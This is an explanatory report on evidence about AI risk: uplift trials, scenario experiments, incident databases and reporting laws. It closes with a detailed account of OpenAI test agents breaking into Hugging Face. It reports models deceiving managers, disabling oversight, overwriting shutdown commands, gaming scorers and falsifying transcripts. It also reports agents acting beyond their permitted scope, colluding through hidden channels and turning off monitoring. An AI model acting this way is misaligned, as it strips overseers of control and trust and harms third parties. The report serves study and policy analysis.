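Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the work took place entirely on a computer. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with AI did better than the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the models' safeguards.

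The study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten of its participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. But weak design alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, and the lowest plausible effect for on-screen work (2.63) is about the same as the highest plausible effect for a typical laboratory task (2.62). The most likely explanation is that models are much better at supplying knowledge than at helping a beginner use it by hand.

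Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested whether language models help people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). People with a little relevant education wrote attack plans using either a model or a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. This is evidence about planning, and a written plan is far from a working weapon. The result also suggests that a single figure for "weapons uplift" would hide important differences between types of weapon.

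Cybersecurity trials avoid that gap, because the attack takes place on a computer. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent during an eight-hour test. The AI group found more real weaknesses and got into more of the network, although the highest individual score came from someone without AI. The AI group also attacked machines outside the permitted area far more often.

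When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent with no person involved, it failed to get a foothold on any internal machine. A test of the agent alone would have missed much of its value to a skilled attacker. In the biology study, by contrast, models working alone often beat novices who used them. People may therefore achieve more or less with a model than its benchmark score suggests, depending on who they are.

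### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study, because researchers can recruit thousands of people for a short conversation and measure how each person's opinion changes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These figures are increases in the average effect, not the share of participants who changed their minds. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the listener mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

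A rule based on a model's size would cover the largest systems but might miss a smaller one that a political campaign had trained to persuade. A duty to test how persuasive and accurate finished products are would fit the finding better.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with stronger human opponents, including elite debaters, and found AI more persuasive. The opponents included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The hazard is real in written exchanges, but its size is much less certain, because people in an experiment have agreed to have the conversation and voters can leave it. However, a campaign that would never pay a champion debater to talk to each voter might be able to afford AI.

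### Deception, shutdown and cheating

Uplift trials concern what people do with a model. To study malfunction, researchers give a model a task and a situation in which breaking a rule would help it succeed. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, review the early experiments, which produced some striking results:

- A model managing an imaginary share portfolio received an insider tip. It sometimes gave its manager a deceptive account of the trade afterwards.
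- Researchers told models to pursue a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some disabled an oversight mechanism. The models in this study included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.
- Models working through a series of maths problems received an instruction to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after an explicit instruction not to.
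- In chess games against a much stronger program, OpenAI's o3 attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think most of this evidence is too weak to show that models scheme, meaning they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Enthusiastic researchers had remembered the impressive moments and never checked how often they would occur by chance.

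They see the same faults in research on AI. One is reliance on anecdote. In a famous story, GPT-4 lied to a human worker to get past a test designed to block bots, but a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and operated the website for the model. Another is a lack of controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and reported that it underperformed, which mainly shows that models follow instructions.

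The scenarios are also contrived. In a well-known experiment, a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his or her affair. The researchers had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do this at work. Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing the menacing story with a dull one. Some shutdown experiments have much the same structure as a test in which a model wavers between two desserts after receiving conflicting advice, which would not be considered a threat to humanity.

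Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that models have beliefs and desires. A model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They also suspect that researchers who worry about AI are inclined to see what they fear. They still think the risk deserves to be taken seriously, which is why they ask for better methods.

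### How strong is the objection?

The objection is stronger against claims about the frequency of such behaviour, or the motive behind it, than against the claim that it can happen. The share-trading paper describes its result as an existence proof that doesn't show how likely the behaviour is in practice. One well-documented case is enough to support the modest claim that the behaviour is possible.

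Contrived settings have a purpose too. Car makers crash cars into walls under conditions that few drivers ever meet, because waiting for real crashes would be worse. But engineers know a lot about real collisions and can relate the tests to them, while nobody knows as much about how often AI agents face both conflicting goals and an easy way to disable their supervision.

Whether the model "wants" anything also matters less than it might seem, because if an agent disables its monitoring, the monitoring is off even if the agent was only following an instruction to finish the task "at all costs". But the cause does affect the remedy. A model that follows reckless instructions too literally may need clearer instructions and tighter permissions, while one that acts against clear instructions needs different training or shouldn't have the access.

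### Later experiments with better controls

More recent studies measure how often a behaviour occurs across many runs and compare conditions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it, for example by looking up a published solution, though it is debatable whether that counts as cheating if nobody has forbidden it. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still had successes that involved cheating, and four cheated more when given some of the instructions against it.

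The 8.5% is the more worrying figure, because it can't be explained as obedience or as a misunderstanding of unstated rules. But the fall from 33.0% shows that a simple precaution can prevent much of the behaviour.

Estimates of cheating depend heavily on how researchers look for it. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of records from the same family of hacking challenges. NIST used older data collected for other purposes and had people confirm each case. It warns that it may have missed some.

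The UK's AI Security Institute also looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, without prompting any model to cheat. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action in its reasoning and then took it anyway, which is hard to explain as a failure to understand the rule.

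*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) meets several of Summerfield's demands. Vaid registered the plans for 17 experiments in advance and changed one condition at a time, using 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When agents heard that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated without seeing an example, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

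The first figure has a weakness, because agents might have taken "passing the tests is enough" as permission to cheat. The comparisons don't have this weakness, because the two groups' conditions differed only in what the agents had seen. They are good evidence that cheating can spread among agents, and that testing one agent alone may understate the risk from a team.

The most serious behaviour is still the hardest to test realistically. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 when its task was only to complete a cybersecurity test. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Comparing three models in similar scenarios gives better evidence than a single anecdote. However, another AI system simulated the whole environment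 and the testers had turned off the model's protective filters, so the results don't show how often the released product would behave this way. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test.

### Gray Swan's cheating figures

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on ordinary tasks, which partly addresses the complaint about menacing stories. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports further results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

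| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might cheat almost as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom of the table, however, is far too large to be due to chance. If a company ran 10,000 tasks like these on each model, it could expect cheating in about 80 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6,280 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

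Cheating here includes fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. A careless employee might do the same, but Gray Swan lists the test under "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks. Summerfield and colleagues object to this sort of labelling. There is some reason to connect cheating with loss of control, since Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

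Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A government that wants to rely on the figures should have someone else repeat the tests.

### From experiments to rules

For deliberate misuse, the extra harm from a model is roughly

number of people who try × rise in their chance of success × harm from each success

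An uplift trial measures how much a model raises people's chance of success, but not how many people will try or how much harm each success would do. If 100 people tried something and the model raised their chance of success from 5% to 10%, five more would succeed, which might be tolerable for a minor fraud but not for an engineered pathogen. The trials are therefore partial evidence of how large a hazard is. They establish that AI adds to people's abilities in hacking, persuasion and biology tasks done on a computer, but its effect on laboratory work remains uncertain.

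Scenario studies mainly help assess whether loss of control is a real hazard. They show that agents sometimes break clear rules without anyone asking them to, which is a necessary part of that hazard. The studies haven't shown that an agent could keep control from people who were trying to stop it, and they can't show how often the test situations arise in ordinary use.

Both designs can help show whether a rule would work. An uplift trial could include a third group that used the same model with its safeguards switched on, to measure how much protection they give. The spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating, since some have reached low rates with very capable models. A legal maximum for the cheating rate on a known test would be risky, though, because developers could train their models to pass the test without changing how they behave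 elsewhere.

Neither design shows that a rule must be international, and the argument for cooperation is mostly practical. Several governments could share the cost of a trial with 880 people, and could start it sooner if developers had to give researchers access before release. Countries without a frontier developer would gain most from such an agreement, as they would from reporting duties.

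## What incident records can show

Experiments can't show how often AI causes harm in ordinary use. Incident records may help because they describe ordinary use. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in some definitions, nearly did. Public databases list thousands of incidents, and the totals keep rising. These totals come mainly from news reports, so they can rise because reporters write more about AI. They can also rise because AI has become more dangerous or because more people use it.

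### From an event to a count

Suppose that a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to people from one district. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six steps between such an event and a database entry:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone recognises that an AI system caused it.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
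4. The record reaches a person who reports it, often a journalist.
5. A database picks up the report.
6. An editor or a program decides that the event fits the database's definition.

The loan refusals will probably never get past the second step, because each applicant sees only their own refusal. If a robotaxi kills a pedestrian in San Francisco, the incident will probably pass all six steps.

Differences in how likely harms are to get through each step multiply. A harm with a 50% chance of getting through each of the six steps has a 1.6% chance of reaching the database, while a harm with an 80% chance at each step has a 26% chance. One type of harm could therefore appear in the database 17 times as often as another that is equally common.

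### Three trackers and two collections

A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record of them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an automated incident monitor. A third tracker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), only sorts entries from the AI Incident Database.

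| | AI Incident Database | OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* | MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports that volunteers submit, mostly news articles | A commercial feed of world news | The AI Incident Database |
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Actual harm (an "incident") or an event that could plausibly lead to it (a "hazard") | Whatever the AI Incident Database includes |
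| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Language models sort the entries by risk and severity |
| Latest count | About 1,800 (the newest entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1828) | About 19,565 in early December 2026 | 1,600 in November 2026 |

The MIT tracker can't confirm a trend in the AI Incident Database, because it uses the same entries. The OECD monitor isn't fully independent of the database either, because both rely on much of the same news.

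The OECD's total is more than ten times as large partly because it includes hazards, which made up 37% of its entries in spring 2026. Of nine entries on the monitor's front page dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards, and five of those reported only a warning or advice from a public figure or an official body. One reported Elon Musk saying that AI could lead to human extinction. Anyone who cites the total as evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore relying partly on such statements.

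The trackers also provide weak evidence about severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small trial in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least that well, but that is a low standard.

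### What a rising count means

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, recounts. A count like this is the product of three things:

count = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The databases measure only the number of reported incidents. If use triples, harm per use halves and the share of incidents reported doubles, that number triples even though each use has become safer.

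Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where an AI incident database can be checked against better records. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together. Allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.20. Counts based on press coverage are probably even less reliable for harms that are less visible than a car crash.

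Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that wider use, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Incident records don't measure how much people use a system, and chatbots show how much that can matter. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with Americans who raised the subject. These failures rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. A legislator who said the harm had grown by two thirds and a company that said chatbots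 had become nearly twice as safe would both be telling the truth. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and their own model gives only a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

Press attention distorts the counts in both directions. More interest in AI brings more reports, but the press stops covering failures once they become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an incident index for insurers, suggests that underreporting is probably the much larger effect. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they seem to get more attention.

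The number of recorded incidents also depends on where editors look. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. Its editor, Atherton, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) against reading such batches as a measure of how often harm occurs. After noticing fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people.

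That search helped correct for the databases' heavy reliance on news in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found none that included a child's own account. It also warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. Sometimes people notice the harm but can't identify the system that caused it. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

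One entry also does not always correspond to one harm. The OECD's software gathers articles for four days after an event, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. A single entry can also cover many harms. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software on more than 20,000 victims.

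These weaknesses matter because the public wants a clear answer. In February 2026 the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported, "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". McGregor lists the coverage among the database's achievements, but the paper by Abraham and colleagues, which McGregor co-wrote, uses it as an example of a newspaper calling an informal post a study.

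### The new reporting laws

Several governments now require companies to report some incidents directly, so records of those incidents don't depend on journalists. The OECD has also published a common reporting framework with a standard set of details to report, such as the country, the industry and the people affected.

| Scheme | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
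|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
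| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| OECD framework | Nobody | Common details for any incident or hazard | None | Whoever adopts the framework |

The duties have different start dates. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and The Next Web reported that the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. The duty for high-risk systems was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for those systems until as late as August 2028. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier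 developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

The definitions leave out most of what the public databases contain. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed to malicious actors. A criminal who clones a voice with free software will not report it, and a $13,000 fraud does not count as a catastrophe under California law. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The American laws are narrower still, but they cover loss of control, where public records are sparsest.

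None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports, though SB 53 requires California to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues say that EU reports go to different bodies, with no mandate to combine or publish them. Nor do the laws require authorities to share reports with countries outside their jurisdiction. If a model failed dangerously in California, a regulator in Kenya might never hear of it, even if Kenyans used the same model.

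A binding international rule could fill this gap with fairly little extra work, because the companies would already have written the reports. The OECD framework would make the reports comparable but can't require anyone to send them.

According to McGregor, fear of creating evidence against themselves also discourages companies from documenting incidents. McGregor therefore advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. McGregor also advises governments to start with security incidents, where sharing is already normal. This may well make products safer, but the public would learn no more about other harms. H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress, would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

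### Three years without a catastrophe

Even perfect reporting would say little about very rare events. Suppose that an AI catastrophe has the same probability p every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of n years without one is

(1 − p)^n

A quiet record rules out a value of p, at 95% confidence, if that value would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that the record can't rule out is

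p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

If three years pass without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on its annual probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. At that rate, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of getting through three years without one.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual probability the record can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

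The 63% figure shows how little the incident record can contribute to the argument. It is not an estimate of the danger, and the point does not depend on the risk being anywhere near that high.

Assuming a constant probability makes the record look more informative than it is. Developers replace their best models every few months, so 300 years of experience with the models of 2023 would not show that those of 2027 were safe. Counting conversations instead of years would give billions of observations, which works for errors that affect individual conversations. But none of those conversations would test the risk of a disaster that requires a capability no model has had yet.

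A single catastrophe would show that the hazard was real but leave its frequency very uncertain. A catastrophe in one of three recorded years is compatible with an annual probability of anywhere from 0.8% to 91%. Incident records can't be used to estimate the probability of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

The evidence for or against a rule on rare disasters therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as tests, experiments and near misses.

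### Frequent harms

Incident data are much more useful for frequent harms. Thousands of reports leave no serious doubt that criminals use AI for fraud and that people use it to make sexual images of others without consent. They settle the first of the four questions, whether the hazard is real, for both harms.

Researchers can also measure the size of these harms, though not from a list of news stories. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from online platforms once a harm is common enough to show up in the general population. If a survey of 10,000 randomly chosen people found that 2% had lost money to a voice-cloning scam in the past year, the true figure would probably lie between 1.7% and 2.3%. Repeating the survey every year would show whether the problem was growing and would settle most of the argument. As Bengio and colleagues noted, such data are still scarce.

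When a harm is frequent, researchers can also test whether rules reduce it. Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, adjusting for press attention and the popularity of deepfake software. They found that incidents fell after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after the Bletchley Declaration or the EU AI Act. They conclude that rules work when they reach the platforms that spread deepfakes, and fail when they can't reach the anonymous people who make them.

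The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The database had very few deepfake incidents in 2020, so a few stories could have produced the fall. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and most of the EU AI Act had not yet taken effect when the data ended. The results are therefore little evidence of what a binding rule would do once governments enforced it.

### What aviation does differently

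Air crashes are rare too, but aviation regulators don't have to wait for hundreds of them because they collect reports of smaller failures. US law requires airlines to report accidents and certain incidents. Pilots, mechanics and others can also report problems through a confidential system, which has received more than a million reports, according to Turri and Dzombak. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

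Near misses can reveal a failing safeguard much sooner than crashes can. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crash happens only if three safeguards fail on the same flight, and that each fails independently on one flight in 100. Crashes then happen on average once in a million flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect one crash a decade, but each safeguard would fail about 1,000 times a year. If one safeguard started to fail twice as often, incident reports would reveal the change within weeks, but detecting it from crashes alone might take decades.

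AI has near misses too. In late October 2026, AI agents in a safety test by the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website. Epoch published an account, which became number 1828 in the AI Incident Database, but didn't name the models because it had not been able to verify independently which ones were involved. Without the names, the record is of little use to other organizations that use the same models.

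A law could fix that problem, but other differences between AI and aviation run deeper:

- Engineers know roughly how a failed safeguard leads to a crash. Nobody has an agreed account of how an agent's misbehaviour in a test would lead to a catastrophe, so nobody knows which near misses to count or how to combine them.
- Aircraft of the same design fly for decades, and each year's reports remain relevant to the next. A model may be out of use before investigators have finished their work.
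- Safeguards against AI may not fail independently. Millions of copies of a model share the same flaws, and if a developer uses one copy to supervise another, both may fail at once.
- Pilots want to avoid crashes, so they have a reason to report a close call. People who try to build a weapon with a chatbot and fail don't tell anyone.

The comparison with aviation therefore works best for malfunctions in widely used products, such as self-driving cars and office agents, and worst for deliberate misuse. It also works only if people feel safe reporting failures. McGregor attributes aviation's success to a "blameless safety culture", in which people treat the first occurrence of a failure as a reason to learn rather than to punish. An AI developer that reports a failure today may face a lawsuit, a fine and bad publicity.

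Independent investigation may be the easiest part to copy. Public databases usually record what happened but not why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, where the database entry listed the cause as "distributional bias". Developers can collect far more detail about their own systems, but outsiders can't learn from it while it stays inside the company. A body with the power to demand that information could learn more from one serious case than anyone could from a hundred press reports in a database. For this reason, a well-documented case such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, matters more than a count of incidents would suggest.

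## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and how it was interpreted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records, so much more is known about this case than about most entries in an incident database. People who accept the same basic facts still disagree about what went wrong.

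### What happened

The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target and bring back proof. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the incident lasted from May to July. Agents got around limits on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps.

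METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the attack. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some of these agents found a place in OpenAI's systems where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

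The attack also appears to have been unnecessary. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check their method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Hugging Face's own investigation had pointed to a simpler motive, stealing the answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

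The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* describes as apparently related to hacking tests. Although the agents reached the internet, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure.

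### Who found out, and when

OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it, Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports. The rest came out in stages:

- 16 July: Hugging Face reports an intrusion. OpenAI confirms five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.
- Early August: OpenAI tells a security conference that its agents had spent weeks exploiting its own test systems before the attack, as Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) recounts.
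- 26 August: OpenAI and METR publish separate reports. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the outside investigation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale falsification by the agents. According to METR, the agents did this because they expected the scoring program to read the transcripts. The falsification was still dishonest, but this makes it weaker evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people.

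There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on what METR calls "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse it. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

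The investigation's biggest limit was its scope. OpenAI set the dates, and it did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. METR's report therefore contains a lot of evidence about what the agents did but much less about what OpenAI's managers knew or should have done. In late July, about a month before publishing its findings, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

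### The UN panel's reading

The UN panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September, two days before a Security Council meeting on AI. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could together lead to loss of control:

1. A misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended. Here it was to pass the test by cheating.
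2. The capability to pursue it. The agents could break into a real company.
3. An environment that allows it. OpenAI's test systems let the agents communicate and reach the internet.

Bengio says that all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The victim was real, unlike those in the staged scenarios that researchers use to study misbehaviour. But the attack began in a hacking test, where some agents could complete their tasks only by cheating. An office assistant with a solvable task works under very different conditions.

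The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. It worries more that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody chose, and that such agents may ignore safety rules they have understood and then hide what they did. If so, better security would have stopped this attack but not removed the tendency behind it, and more capable agents might find a way around that security too.

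The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen, but it also refuses to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, goes beyond both the panel's position and the investigation's findings in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she calls the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last.

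OpenAI clearly failed to constrain its agents, which is one part of loss of control. But it didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so the attack can't show whether the agents could have resisted an attempt to stop them. More relevant evidence came later, in October, when OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

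The brief isn't independent confirmation of METR's findings, because the panel drew on them, along with the two companies' disclosures and wider research.

### The case for ordinary corporate failure

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, reject the panel's emphasis on misalignment. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the technology did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say the agents took harmful shortcuts because the company gave them a fixed goal with no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They think the panel has presented the company's negligence as a technical problem with AI.

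They also object to the choice of case, arguing that by starting with a spectacular incident involving agents, the panel implied that agents were the problem and paid less attention to which company had built the system and why it had skimped on security. This is a good reason not to treat the case as typical, but a weaker reason not to study it, since few other cases come with thousands of internal records.

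Their third complaint is about the panel's language. The panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and don't imply a humanlike mind, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that an agent's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training and what it has just read, and that it reveals no intention. That is a reason for caution about METR's account of the motive, which depends partly on such text. It doesn't affect the finding that hundreds of agents took part in a break-in, which the records of their actions also show.

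The claim that the system worked as built doesn't rule out a technical failure, since even a collapsing bridge does what its design and load make it do. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack another company, and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. A developer that can't predict when its training will produce this behaviour has a technical problem as well as a management problem.

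Finally, they criticise the panel's opacity. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues had already complained in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), that the panel left unclear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Ahmed later reported, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026), that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A state that disliked the brief's conclusions could use these ties as a reason to ignore it, even though they don't make the brief wrong.

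### Which facts would separate the readings

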